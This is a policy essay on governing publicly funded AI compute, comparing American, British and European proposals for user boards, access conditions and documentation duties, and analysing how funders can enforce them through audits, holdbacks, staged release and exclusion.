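# Governance of publicly funded compute: user boards, audit duties and documentation obligations

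## What publicly funded compute is and what can be asked of its users

Public compute is computing power that governments fund for chosen users, either on public machines or through subsidised commercial cloud services. Governments have funded supercomputers since the first ones, which served weapons laboratories, weather forecasters and climate scientists. For decades, most outside users were academics. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, widened the demand. Training a large one takes thousands of specialised chips, which most universities and young companies cannot afford. Several governments now offer computing time specifically for AI.

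*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI, defines public compute loosely, by the source of the money. On that definition, a machine is public even if its users keep private everything they make on it. Campaigners often want "public" to mean more. The Mozilla Foundation, for instance, argues that public AI should create shared resources and serve people whom the market neglects. A funder that wants some of this has to ask for it, usually through an access condition, which is a duty, such as publishing the results, that the recipient accepts in exchange for computing time.

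The funder is the body that pays, the operator is the centre that runs the machine, and the recipient is the person or organisation that gets the time. More than one organisation can stand between the funder and the recipient. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, is setting up an operations center for the National AI Research Resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and the operations center will coordinate the federal and private organisations that supply the machines. A duty the funder writes may therefore pass through two other organisations before anyone checks whether the recipient has met it.

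The recipient gets an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time granted to one project for a set period. It is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. Sixty-four processors running for a day use 1,536 GPU-hours, whether or not the work succeeds. Commercial buyers use the same unit, and S&P Global Energy, a price-reporting company, has begun to publish daily US prices for four models of Nvidia chip in dollars per GPU-hour. An allocation has to name the chip as well as the number of hours, because hours on different chips are not interchangeable. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists Nvidia's H100 at $2.82 an hour and the newer B200 at $3.68.

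### Four forms of provision

Davies and Vipra sort public compute into four types, which differ in who holds the machine. That largely determines how much control the funder keeps over the recipient.

General-purpose machines are large supercomputers built for many sciences, like those of the US Department of Energy. They are run by public or publicly funded centres, whose staff can log every job, suspend an account and reject a user's next application. This is about as much control as a funder ever has. But once a recipient has copied a trained model onto its own computers, the operator can no longer see or control what happens to it. Staff who have spent their careers on physics simulations may also find it hard to judge what a language-model training run is for.

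AI machines offer the same controls, and their support staff can ask better questions because they know the workload. But governments often build these programmes with private partners. The pilot of the American resource combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. Where a company lends the computers, it presumably also holds the usage records, so the funder has to get them from a donor it does not want to antagonise.

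Decentralised provision spreads public money over a network of smaller facilities, which may be publicly or privately owned. China's city-owned data centres are the main example. The funder acts through local bodies with their own interests, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) describes China's access conditions as varying with local implementation. A recipient excluded from one centre can apply to another unless the centres share their records.

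In market-based provision, the state pays part of the bill when a user rents computing power from a commercial cloud company. Davies and Vipra conclude that this gives public bodies less control over both the infrastructure and what people build with it. They state this explicitly only for market-based provision; for the other three forms, the degree of public control has to be inferred from who holds the machine and its logs. Unlike the owner of a supercomputer, however, the funder can pay in instalments, or pay only after the user has shown how the hours were used.

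Most programmes mix these forms. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers, teachers and some small businesses access to federal supercomputers and to cloud credits donated by firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*). The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, founded in 2018, pools European Union and national money, about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, to fund supercomputers that researchers across Europe can use for free. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers researchers time on AI machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. The IndiaAI Mission, which replaced an earlier plan for a single public cluster of 10,000 GPUs, subsidises AI chips that approved users rent from private suppliers.

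### A start-up with 100,000 GPU-hours

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a start-up receives 100,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips to train a language model. If it runs 256 chips at once, the allocation lasts a little over 16 days. The amount of training it can do in that time depends on the chip and on how well the software uses it, but the allocation's monetary value is easy to calculate.

An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price the allocation is worth $274,000. The provisional median of advertised prices was $3.53, which would make it $353,000. The lower figure is the better guide because it reflects what customers paid. Both figures measure what the start-up saves. The cost to the state depends on how cheaply it bought and runs the machine.

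A grant of 100,000 GPU-hours is large for a young company but small for a national programme. Nagar and Eaves put the whole capacity of NAIRR, as of August 2025, at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s. A system of that size can supply 100,000 GPU-hours in 20 hours. No funder can spend a month scrutinising every 20 hours of machine time, which is one reason some proposals scale the checks to the size of the request.

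The value of an allocation also changes over time. SemiAnalysis's H100 price index averaged $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, so the value of the same 100,000 hours fell from $662,000 to $280,000. A rule that requires an audit above $500,000 would have applied to the start-up in 2023 but not in 2026, although the computation was identical. In a voucher scheme, the recipient gets only part of the value. Some Chinese cities cover 40 to 50 per cent of the price for AI start-ups, which would put the public contribution to this project at about $110,000 to $137,000.

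### From application to final report

Procedures differ between centres, but an allocation commonly passes through five steps, and a funder can attach a different duty to each.

The start-up first submits an application describing the model it wants to train, the data, the team and the number of compute hours it needs. The application is the natural place for a documentation duty, an obligation to record facts about the work and hand them over or publish them. The funder might ask for a list of the text collections the model will learn from, with the licence of each. This is easy to ask for at this stage because the start-up still wants the compute. Eligibility rules also apply at this stage. Saudi Arabia, for example, requires start-ups to register in the country before they can receive subsidised compute.

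The next step is peer review, in which outside scientists judge whether the project deserves the time and the operator's engineers judge whether it will run. Britain and the United States both allocate research time on merit. A funder worried about dangerous uses can add tiered review, which subjects larger or riskier requests to more checks. A request for 1,000 hours might need only a form, while the start-up's request for 100,000 would need a written account of how someone could misuse the finished model.

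Users can also have a say in running the facility through review, since somebody has to decide what counts as merit and who waits in the queue. They are represented by a user board, which may advise on decisions or take part in them. An advisory board that wants a tenth of the machine set aside for small companies can recommend this, but the operator can decline, whereas a board with a vote can help pass it. NSF has asked its new operations center to gather input from researchers, which is an advisory arrangement, and does not mention a vote.

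If the project passes, the start-up signs a user agreement, which has to contain everything the funder hopes to enforce later. Davies and Vipra found conditions on safety practices, licences and business models, open publication, and public benefit. Conditions on open publication and the choice of licence were the most common. The agreement should also settle whether the project counts as proprietary use, meaning that the recipient keeps the results private and usually pays a fee to do so.

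Users can also be asked to promise a commons contribution, which is a release of models, data, code or findings for others to reuse, in return for public compute. The wording of this promise needs care. Nagar and Eaves report that EuroHPC opens its machines to companies that commit to publishing their results. For a start-up, "results" could mean an eight-page paper with a table of test scores, or it could also include the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone could then download and run. The paper would take a few days to write, while releasing the weights may mean giving away the company's whole business.

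Once the jobs are running, the operator can carry out an audit of use, which checks whether the recipient is using the machine as it said it would. The operator might find from the logs that 30,000 of the 100,000 hours went on a paying customer's project, or that the start-up lent its account to another firm. India's programme forbids the resale of subsidised compute, but such a ban has little effect unless somebody checks the logs. This is also the last stage at which the funder still has something the recipient needs. The operator can therefore use a holdback, which means keeping back, say, the last 20,000 hours, worth about $55,000, until the start-up has delivered an interim report.

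The team ends by submitting a final report that states what it trained, on which data, and how many hours it used. Two more audit duties apply at this stage. A financial audit checks the spending and matters most in voucher schemes, where an auditor would compare the cloud company's invoices with the start-up's claims and check whether another grant had already paid the same bill. A model audit examines the system itself. Testers might try to make it give weapon-making instructions or reveal personal data from its training text. They need access to the model, which the start-up by now holds on its own servers. The commons contribution is also due around this time. The start-up has used up its hours by then, so the funder can only refuse future requests, withhold any unpaid money or go to court.

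### The case for conditions and the case against

The main argument for conditions is that the public should get a return. Davies and Vipra use the term "value capture" for the opposite outcome, in which the public pays and private interests take the benefit, either by using the facility directly or by selling what came out of it. Nagar and Eaves's reasoning supports a commons contribution in particular. They justify public compute by the economics of public goods such as scientific knowledge, which nobody can keep others from using and which one person's use does not diminish. The people who make such goods earn little from them, so the state has to help with the inputs. If that is why the state gave the start-up $274,000 of computing time, the justification fails when the start-up publishes nothing. The argument is weaker where the programme has another purpose. Europe's AI Factories, computing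 hubs tied to EuroHPC, exist partly to help European start-ups grow, so a profitable company is itself part of the return.

Preventing misuse is a narrower aim and easier to defend. Computing time has a market price and many buyers, so a recipient who got it free can profit by reselling it. A recipient can also use it to train a harmful model. Few people would object in principle to rules against either, but people disagree about how much checking those rules justify.

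The third ground is accountability. A parliament or a newspaper should be able to find out who received public computing time and what came of it. Davies and Vipra warn that programmes may keep serving the small group of researchers and businesses who already know how to use public machines, and a funder with no record of applicants and outcomes cannot tell whether this is happening.

However, these conditions also burden recipients. Many already lack the skills to use a supercomputer well, and paperwork takes time from the few people who have them. Much of the paperwork also doesn't shrink with the project. For example, describing the training data takes about as long for a small project as for a large one. An allocation of 1,000 GPU-hours is worth only $2,740, less than an engineer's monthly pay in most of Europe or the United States. Conditions that seem modest for the start-up's 100,000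 hours would cancel out the benefit of an allocation that small.

Heavy conditions may also keep good applicants away. Davies and Vipra, who favour conditions, say that overly restrictive ones could deter valuable research and innovation. This is plausible, especially for companies that can rent the same chips commercially and will do so once the duties cost more than the subsidy saves. But this is a judgement, and their study did not measure the effect. It draws on desk research, two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 people. The interviewees it names come from government, universities, the operators and policy groups, and none is identified as the head of a start-up that accepted or declined an allocation.

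Academics worry instead that whoever controls the machine gains a say over what they study and publish. They rarely mind duties to publish, since they would publish anyway. Safety review concerns them more, because a reviewer who can refuse computing time for a risky experiment can also refuse it for an unwelcome one, and a researcher with no other source of chips cannot run the project elsewhere.

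Companies object mainly that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. A start-up's training data mixture, code and weights are what it has to sell, and a rival could use all of them. Requiring companies to show this material to an auditor in confidence, instead of publishing it, would partly meet the objection. It would also serve accountability and the prevention of misuse quite well, but it would do nothing for public return, because no one else can use a model that only an auditor has seen.

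## What expert bodies have proposed

Most of the evidence available to governments that want to attach conditions to public compute comes from consultation. A task force, institute or foundation asks experts what should happen and writes up a design. This shows fairly well what those experts would accept and what worries them, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a duty works when a recipient would rather not perform it. The weight a proposal deserves therefore depends partly on which experts its writers consulted.

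### The American design of 2023

The fullest design is the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the plan Congress ordered in 2020 for the National AI Research Resource. The task force's 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations, and included a vice president of Google Cloud. They held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts and received 84 responses to their first call for comments, from groups as different as Nvidia and the American Civil Liberties Union. Only about two dozen people and organisations commented on their interim report, and a listening session planned for two hours ended after 55 minutes and eight speakers.

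Operators of supercomputers were well represented. One member, Dan Stanzione, was executive director of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now helps to run NSF's operations center for the resource. Five university researchers and the co-founder of a start-up formed a panel of users, and specialists in privacy and civil rights had a separate panel. But none of the named speakers or consulted experts came from an inspector general's office or the Government Accountability Office, which check federal spending, and the design is least detailed in the areas where they could have contributed most.

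The Task Force divided authority among several bodies. A Steering Committee of senior officials from federal agencies would set the strategy, approve the budget and select the suppliers of computing power. A Program Management Office of eight to ten federal staff, which most members wanted to place in NSF, would supervise the contract with an Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would be a non-governmental organisation, perhaps a consortium of universities, with $55 million to $65 million a year to write the policies, organise the review of applications and support users. Universities, national laboratories and cloud companies would run most of the machines, so they would presumably keep the detailed logs of who ran what.

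Four boards would advise the Operating Entity: a science board, a technology board, an ethics board and a User Committee. Each would have six to eight members serving three-year terms and would meet at least twice a year. Most User Committee members would be AI researchers, with some people from industry and a few government officials. The committee could request particular resources, such as a new type of chip or dataset, and the Operating Entity would have to evaluate its requests at least once a year. It could also comment on the indicators used to evaluate the whole resource. But it would have no vote, and the draft bill attached to the plan does not require reasons for turning a request down.

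The Operating Entity would also pick the members of its advisory boards, after an open call, and would pass their written advice on to the federal bodies. The draft bill is somewhat better on this point because the Program Management Office would choose the members from names that the Operating Entity's director recommends, and would publish each board's membership, meeting dates and main recommendations every year. Outsiders could then see if users had made the same request for several years without getting it. PRACE, a European partnership for supercomputing, has gone further by proposing an independent user forum.

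### What a recipient would have to do

The hypothetical start-up that wants 100,000 GPU-hours could apply only if it already held a federal small-business research grant or something similar. It would then meet most of its duties before running any jobs.

Larger requests would get more scrutiny. For about $1,000 of computing time (some 365 H100 GPU-hours at the October 2026 price), staff would check a short form and answer within two weeks. The start-up's request is far larger, so it would go to a panel of peer reviewers that meets every three months. The Task Force scaled this review mainly by cost, whereas GovAI, a research institute that sent it comments, has proposed tiered review aimed at safety. Because AI workloads are hard to estimate in advance, the plan also lets users top up an allocation through supplements, advances and transfers. A project could therefore start small and grow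 past the threshold for panel review without ever going to a panel, unless the operator reviews the total as well as each addition.

Proposals would also undergo an ethics review. The Operating Entity and the Ethics Advisory Board would write the criteria, which would cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The Steering Committee would review the criteria, and the Operating Entity would publish them. Every user would have to complete training on these three subjects before getting access and every year after that.

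The main documentation duty is a public registry. Each entry would list the project's name, team, data, methods, expected value to the public, and deliverables with their due dates. The draft bill calls for updates at least every three months. Most of this information is already in the application, so the registry adds little work for recipients, and outsiders can use it to notice if a promised dataset never appears. It probably provides more accountability for the work required than any other duty in the plan.

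The Task Force wanted data, code and publications from federally funded research to be as open as possible, but it weakened this contribution to the commons by exempting small businesses with federal research grants from the open-source requirement. Those are the only companies that would ordinarily qualify for free access, so the duty would fall mainly on academics, many of whom would publish anyway, while start-ups could keep their code closed. The draft bill is weaker still and refers to policies that "encourage" open source.

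The Task Force asked for a confidential way to report misconduct early, easily and safely. The draft bill would let almost anyone use it, including students, suppliers' employees and members of the public, and would allow anonymous reports. The Ethics Advisory Board would examine whether recipients use the resource ethically and would handle complaints, including those the User Committee passes on. The Operating Entity would define, adjudicate and remedy violations, with guidance from its boards and the Program Management Office. It would have little reason to look for violations, however, because it would also allocate the computing time and be evaluated on results such as the number of users. The sample indicators in the plan's appendix count users, start-ups and papers but not audits or proven violations, although the plan does call for some measure of how quickly staff deal with concerns.

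The draft bill also requires a process for auditing research done on the resource for privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and trustworthiness. It leaves open who would carry out the audits and how often, whether auditors could examine a model on the recipient's own servers, and what would happen to a recipient that failed an audit.

Suppliers would face much firmer rules than recipients. An outside evaluator would assess each supplier midway through its term. A supplier that fell short of expectations would go on probation, and one that kept failing would lose its place. Neither the governance chapter nor the draft bill has anything comparable for recipients, probably because a supplier holds a multi-year contract with milestones, whereas a recipient gets a quantity of credits, possibly from a different agency. That weaker relationship makes the lack of a penalty for recipients more serious.

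### The Ada Lovelace Institute's conditions

Davies and Vipra published their study two years later and consulted a smaller group. They interviewed officials, academics and policy specialists, and held two roundtables with civil society groups and researchers, including the Trades Union Congress and the AI Now Institute. Their published lists of participants include nobody from a chip maker or a large cloud company. This fits their concern about industry lobbying, but it also means that suppliers never had to say which conditions they could build into their systems.

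To counter lobbying, Davies and Vipra propose an independent advisory body with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, clear rules on conflicts of interest, and published criteria for funding decisions. They also suggest "cooling off" periods before officials can take jobs with the firms they dealt with. It is unclear how much power the body would have, because they call it advisory but also want it to manage compute programmes and allocate resources, which involves making decisions.

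The proposed duties go further than the American ones. Facilities might require users to publish their findings and share the models they train, but let them build commercial products afterwards. They might also require responsible development practices and safety testing, with advice from regulators and standards bodies. For the start-up, sharing the model is by far the most expensive of these duties. Programmes could instead take a share of the profits or equity, which would bring the public a return without giving the model to rivals. Davies and Vipra found that programmes rarely do this, which they attribute to the programmes' focus on basic research.

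Davies and Vipra's recommendation on energy comes closest to an enforcement tool. Users might have to report how much power their jobs consume and show that they have tried to reduce it, and facilities could charge less for efficient workloads or give them priority. An operator can measure power use on its own machine, without relying on the recipient's word, and can automatically move wasteful jobs down the queue. Openness and safety testing have no such tool. Davies and Vipra acknowledge that "specific mechanisms remain underdeveloped" and that many of the levers belong to research funders, universities and regulators instead of the compute programme. They are probably right, but this leaves a funder with reasonable requests and no procedure for dealing with a recipient that ignores them.

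### Conditional computing and reciprocity

A few months later, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) gave the idea of access conditions a name in *Public AI*, a white paper commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and supported by Open Future, a European think tank. The paper is a policy argument by four authors. Its 18 named reviewers come mostly from research and policy organisations, with one from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and two from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. None is listed as representing EuroHPC or a national ministry, so the people who would have to write the conditions into agreements are largely absent.

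Sieker and colleagues propose "conditional computing", the principle that public investment in AI should, wherever possible, carry rules about how people develop and use the technology. The principle applies especially to computing power, because it is scarce and public money should buy something the public wants, such as openness. They rank AI projects on a six-level scale from mostly private to fully public, and place public supercomputers only at level three. In their view, a state-owned machine ranks higher only if its access conditions make its outputs available to others.

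Reciprocity extends the obligation beyond the recipient. Anyone who benefits from public AI resources should ensure that later applications and derived products follow the same governance principles, which include openness, privacy, copyright and sustainability. If the start-up trains a model on public compute and a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic tool from it, the tool should also meet those principles, even though the supplier never signed an agreement with the funder.

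A licence is the natural way to pass such duties along. Some software licences already require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms, and a model licence could too. But Sieker and colleagues also want models released under open-source licences, which on the usual definition cannot restrict the purposes for which people use the work. A licence can therefore keep a derived model open, but it cannot easily require the hospital supplier to protect privacy or save energy and still be open source. Even valid terms can be enforced only if someone discovers that the tool derives from the start-up's model and the copyright holder, normally the start-up, is willing to sue.

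The recommendations on compute are more practical because they spell out who should receive it. Sieker and colleagues would first secure enough computing time for fully open projects, including ones that publish their training data, to keep at least one open model close to the best proprietary ones. They would also expand access for universities and public research institutes, partly to keep talented people from leaving for company laboratories. They want governments to coordinate their programmes across borders. They complain that existing programmes often lack effective ways to allocate time, and they want any large new facility to begin with a survey of who needs how much.

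Choosing projects that are already open is easier than making closed ones open up. A team that has released its data and code before will probably do so again, and the operator can check that record before granting any hours. New teams have no such record, so they could only promise to be open, and the funder would have to enforce that promise. The paper offers little help with enforcement because it does not aim to provide detailed blueprints.

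### Proposals of 2026

Much of the European debate has since moved to the AI gigafactories, planned sites much larger than the existing AI Factories and backed by up to €20 billion of public money. In the policy brief *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), who also co-wrote the white paper, name public control as one of three pillars of public AI, alongside equal access and public goals. Control may mean citizens taking part in governance, or the public holding majority stakes in successful innovations. Either would give the public a permanent means of influence, unlike a one-off condition. They warn that without requirements for access and control, the more than €1 billion that the EU plans to spend on bringing AI into strategic industries could mainly subsidise private firms.

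Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief*, a summary of the same work, favours gigafactories that pool demand from companies, start-ups, universities and public bodies, since many public-interest uses do not need extreme amounts of computing power. ADR Association's open letter *AI Gigafactories* (2026) asks for open standards, so that European firms can build on the sites without being locked into a closed system. This is sensible, but it places the duty on those who design and equip the facility and none on its users.

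Contracts may also be the wrong instrument for sites like these. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* cites Ducuing's argument that contracts and investment mechanisms are poorly suited to shaping access deliberately. The criticism concerns agreements with the companies that co-finance the sites. An agreement with a single user is simpler, but the two are connected through the way the sites are funded. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* explains that under the EU's tender, public bodies would support the sites by guaranteeing to buy computing time. A funder can attach conditions to the hours it buys and gives away, but it will have much less say over the hours the owners sell to others.

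These texts are advocacy, and none draws on a consultation as broad as the American one. They also come from a fairly small circle, so their agreement with the 2025 white paper gives it little independent support.

### The proposals side by side

The three main proposals overlap a good deal on what recipients should do. They have much less to offer on checking and penalties.

| Proposal | Who sits on the board | Decides or advises | Duties on recipients | Who checks | Penalty for recipients |
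|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Task Force | User Committee: mostly AI researchers, some industry, a few officials | Advises | Yearly training, ethics review, registry entry; open data, code and papers where possible | Operating Entity and its Ethics Advisory Board; no auditor named | None named |
| Davies and Vipra | Academics, civil society, smaller companies | Unclear: "advisory", but allocates resources | Publish findings, share models, test for safety, report energy use | Not named | None named, apart from worse prices or priority for inefficient jobs |
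| Sieker and colleagues | Left open | Left open; a public institution would coordinate | Serve public goals such as openness; pass the principles on to later products | Not named | None named |

Suppose a university team agrees to release a model, uses all its computing hours and then keeps the model private because a company has offered to buy it. Under the American design, a member of the public could compare the registry with what the team had released and file a complaint, which the Operating Entity would judge by rules it has yet to write. Under the scheme that Davies and Vipra sketch, the team would clearly be in breach, but nobody has the job of noticing. The team would also be in breach under conditional computing, which makes no one in particular responsible for acting. In all three cases, whoever drafts the user agreement would have to choose an inspector, a deadline and a consequence,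 such as a holdback or a ban on future applications, with almost no guidance from the expert proposals.

### The case for few conditions

Some people prioritise fast, wide access over better enforcement. The best evidence for their view comes from *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) by Interface, a European think tank. It draws on ten interviews in Poland: one with the host of an AI Factory, four with industry associations and research bodies, and five with start-ups in health care, life sciences, space and defence. The start-ups welcomed free computing time, provided that access was quick and unbureaucratic, their data and intellectual property were protected, and they could switch easily between AI Factories and commercial clouds.

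These wishes conflict with several of the duties above. A company that trains a model on hospital records usually cannot publish them, and might need new legal agreements before an auditor could see them. Easy switching also weakens the operator's position, because if the start-up can move its work to a commercial cloud in an afternoon, a holdback costs it no more than the market price of the missing hours.

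The evidence is thin, though. It comes from only five start-ups, and neither of Poland's two AI Factories was operating when Interface interviewed them, so they were describing what they expected to need. The start-ups also work in sectors where firms already keep records for regulators, so a documentation duty that accepted the same records might burden them less than it would an ordinary software company.

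The Task Force wanted to reach researchers at colleges with little computing power and little federal funding. Paperwork burdens these colleges most, so each extra form favours universities that are already well equipped. Many of these newcomers need little computing power. The people Davies and Vipra interviewed said that most researchers and start-ups want a small cluster of chips for development work, and that AI projects often need time on demand instead of a place in a competition. A panel that meets every three months serves them badly. The American plan partly addresses this with a two-week route for small requests. It also sets aside 5 to 10 per cent of resources for the Operating Entity's leaders to allocate at their discretion, for example in an emergency like the COVID-19 pandemic.

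Each gigafactory would need at least €4–5 billion, and the EU's tender calls for a "market-driven model" to keep the sites financially sustainable, according to Open Future. Private investors who share this cost will want paying customers, so they are also unlikely to welcome rules that send those customers to an American cloud company.

All this is a strong argument against slow review before small allocations and against making companies publish everything they produce, but a much weaker one against duties that apply later or whose results stay confidential. A registry entry copied from the application delays nobody, and a confidential audit does not expose the model to competitors. The Polish start-ups asked for access without bureaucracy, which does not rule out obligations.

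## Why duties on recipients are hard to enforce: the theory

The funder relies on the recipient to carry out the user agreement, whatever its terms, and the recipient knows far more about the work. A start-up given 100,000 GPU-hours knows which texts it trained on, which test results it left out of its report and whether the project had much chance of success. The funder has only what the start-up tells it and what the operator can read from the logs.

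Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem. A principal has resources but lacks the skill to do a job, so it delegates the job to an agent that has the skill but also its own interests. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes two difficulties this creates for science funding. Before the award, the funder cannot tell which applicants are the most able or which intend to keep their promises (adverse selection). Afterwards, it cannot see whether the recipient is doing what it agreed to do (moral hazard). The model fits real grants fairly well. *Principals, agents and contracts* (Caswill, 2003) compared awards by nine funders in six countries and one supranational funder, and found that all were contracts for delegating resources.

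Braun and Guston report that funding agencies tend to become closely involved with the scientists they pay, because they need the scientists' cooperation to do their own job. A supercomputer's operator is in much the same position, and may be reluctant to punish a research group whose results it hopes to show to its own funder.

### The compliance condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. For an access condition, this means that a recipient who cares only about its own costs and benefits will comply when

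*c* ≤ *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that the funder detects a breach and acts on it, and *L* is what the recipient then loses. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives a simple case: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100.

Suppose the start-up has promised to document its training data and prepare its model for outside testers, which would cost $40,000 in staff time. If the funder detects a breach, it demands repayment of the allocation's full value, $274,000 at the October 2026 price. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $13,700, so the start-up saves money by defaulting. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected penalty is $54,800, so the start-up complies. The expected penalty equals the cost of complying when the chance of detection is 14.6 per cent.

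That is harder to reach than it sounds, because *p* is the product of three chances: that the funder inspects the project, that the inspector finds the breach, and that someone is willing to impose the penalty. If the funder inspects 40 per cent of projects, finds half of the breaches and penalises half of those it finds, *p* is 10 per cent and the expected penalty is $27,400, so the start-up would still default.

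Mistaken penalties weaken the incentive further. Stigler points out that punishing innocent people encourages offences, because it narrows the difference between obeying and disobeying. If the funder wrongly penalises 6 per cent of compliant recipients, a 20 per cent chance of punishment for non-compliance adds only 14 percentage points of risk. That extra risk is worth $38,360 to the start-up, which is just too little to make it comply.

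A funder that cannot afford more inspections might try to raise the penalty instead, since doubling *L* has the same effect on the formula as doubling *p*. Becker notes, however, that people with judicial experience generally think offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Stigler warns that a very heavy penalty for small offences removes the reason to avoid large ones. If a start-up already loses its whole allocation for a late report, the penalty no longer deters it from reselling the hours too.

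The funder has to keep inspecting even when inspections seem pointless. Recipients do best by neglecting their duties if the funder trusts them all. If it checks them all, they comply, and the checks then look like a waste of money, which tempts the funder to stop. Braun and Guston report that van der Meulen's 1998 game-theory model of this problem has no stable outcome unless the two sides expect a long relationship. A funder can partly escape the cycle by announcing a fixed rate of random inspection and keeping to it in years when the inspectors find nothing.

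### Holdback and staged release

A holdback avoids most of this. If the operator keeps the last 20,000 hours until the start-up has delivered its documentation and given the testers access, complying costs the start-up $40,000, while not complying means a guaranteed loss of $54,800, so it complies. Holding back 20 per cent of the hours therefore gives the start-up the same incentive as a 20 per cent chance of having to repay everything, but without random inspections. The start-up has to provide the evidence itself. The threat is also more credible than a threat to sue, because the operator can give the hours to someone else at no cost if the evidence doesn't arrive.

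A holdback ensures delivery much better than it ensures quality. The operator can see at once whether a report or a set of model weights has arrived, but it needs an expert to tell whether the description of the training data is true.

ACCESS, which allocates time on a set of American research machines, many of them funded by NSF, already uses a holdback for small and medium-sized projects. It awards up to half of the available credits at the start and releases the rest after the researchers submit a progress report of no more than three pages. On an allocation like the start-up's, half would be worth $137,000. That is far more than is needed to get researchers to write a short report, so the same holdback could enforce a much more expensive duty.

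The holdback's effect, however, depends on how much the held hours are worth to the recipient. For a start-up that can buy hours elsewhere, they are worth at most the market price. At any price below $2 per GPU-hour, the 20,000 hours would be worth less than the $40,000 duty. They may even be worth nothing. If the start-up finishes training after 75,000 hours and the agreement forbids it to resell the rest, it can ignore the holdback.

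This is common on research machines. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives figures for a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre. On 1 October 2024, 23.9 per cent of projects had already used at least 90 per cent of their initial GPU award, and another 39.7 per cent were on pace to do so by the end of the year. The remaining projects, more than a third of the total, were on pace to use less than 90 per cent, so at least half of a 20 per cent holdback would have been useless to them. The holdback would probably have mattered a great deal to projects that had nearly run out by October.

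Staged release gives the start-up a reason to comply throughout the project. The operator could divide the allocation into four parts of 25,000 hours, each worth $68,500, and ask for $10,000 worth of the promised work before releasing each part. For instance, the start-up would submit a list of data sources before the first part and early test results before the third. The start-up then never has a large amount of promised work outstanding, and the operator learns early if the project is in trouble. But each stage requires another review, and if a review takes a month, engineers are left waiting for the machine. Braun and Guston point out that principals can also fail to deliver what they promised. A fair agreement would therefore bind the operator too, perhaps by releasing the next hours automatically if the operator has not replied within two weeks.

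The operator can measure compliance with some duties directly, without an inspector or a document. ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information* describes a rule for one of the US Energy Department's allocation programmes. A project that has used less than 10 per cent of its hours by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of its unused balance. If the start-up were in that programme and had used 5,000 hours, it would lose 23,750 hours, worth about $65,000. It would get a reminder two weeks earlier and could ask for an exemption. Few duties concerning models or data are as easy to enforce, because here detection is certain and the penalty takes away hours the operator still controls.

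### After the hours are gone

Once the operator has nothing left to withhold, the funder needs other instruments, and each works on some recipients and barely affects others.

Repayment deters a recipient only up to the amount of money it has, even though it looks like the most severe penalty. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. If the start-up has $30,000 left, a demand for $274,000 deters it no more than a demand for $30,000 would. Fulfilling the duty costs $40,000, so the start-up would default even if it were certain to be caught. Repayment does not deter a company that has closed, because it has nothing to lose.

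Shavell's model also suggests a better way to write safety duties. In it, a rule that makes people pay for harm only if they failed to take proper care induces care at lower levels of wealth than a rule that makes them pay for any harm they cause, because taking care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. A funder should therefore get more care from a poor start-up by specifying which tests it must run before release, and excusing it from liability if it ran them, than by threatening to charge it for any damage its AI model does.

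Exclusion from future calls works when the recipient expects to apply again. Suppose the start-up thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning another allocation of the same size. Exclusion would cost it $82,200 on average, so it would comply if the chance of detection was at least about one half. A university group that applies every year has much more to lose, while a start-up that has just raised enough money to rent its own chips has almost nothing to lose. The ban has to apply to people as well as organisations, or the founders can register a new company and apply again. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility near Chicago has a sensible rule of this kind for one programme. Under its *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, if a project's final report is more than 15 days late, the facility blocks new projects in that programme that have the same lead researcher or co-leader.

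Licence terms bind the people who use a model after release, so they do nothing about a start-up that never releases its model. The usual example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an open scientific collaboration trained using a public grant of compute on a national supercomputer and released under a Responsible AI License, but its makers wanted to release it. If a recipient no longer wants to release its model, the funder needs a duty to release it in the user agreement. To act against later users, the funder probably also needs its own right to enforce the licence.

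Publicly naming a recipient that breaches its duties costs the funder little and doesn't require a court. The prospect should worry a university, or a company that sells to hospitals and government departments, but an unknown company with few customers can probably tolerate it. Naming is also hard to reverse if the funder has made a mistake.

A sale can defeat several of these instruments at once. If another firm buys only the start-up's model and code, the promise to publish may stay with a start-up that no longer owns them. The agreement can require the start-up to pass its duties on to any buyer, but the funder must still find out about the sale and enforce the clause.

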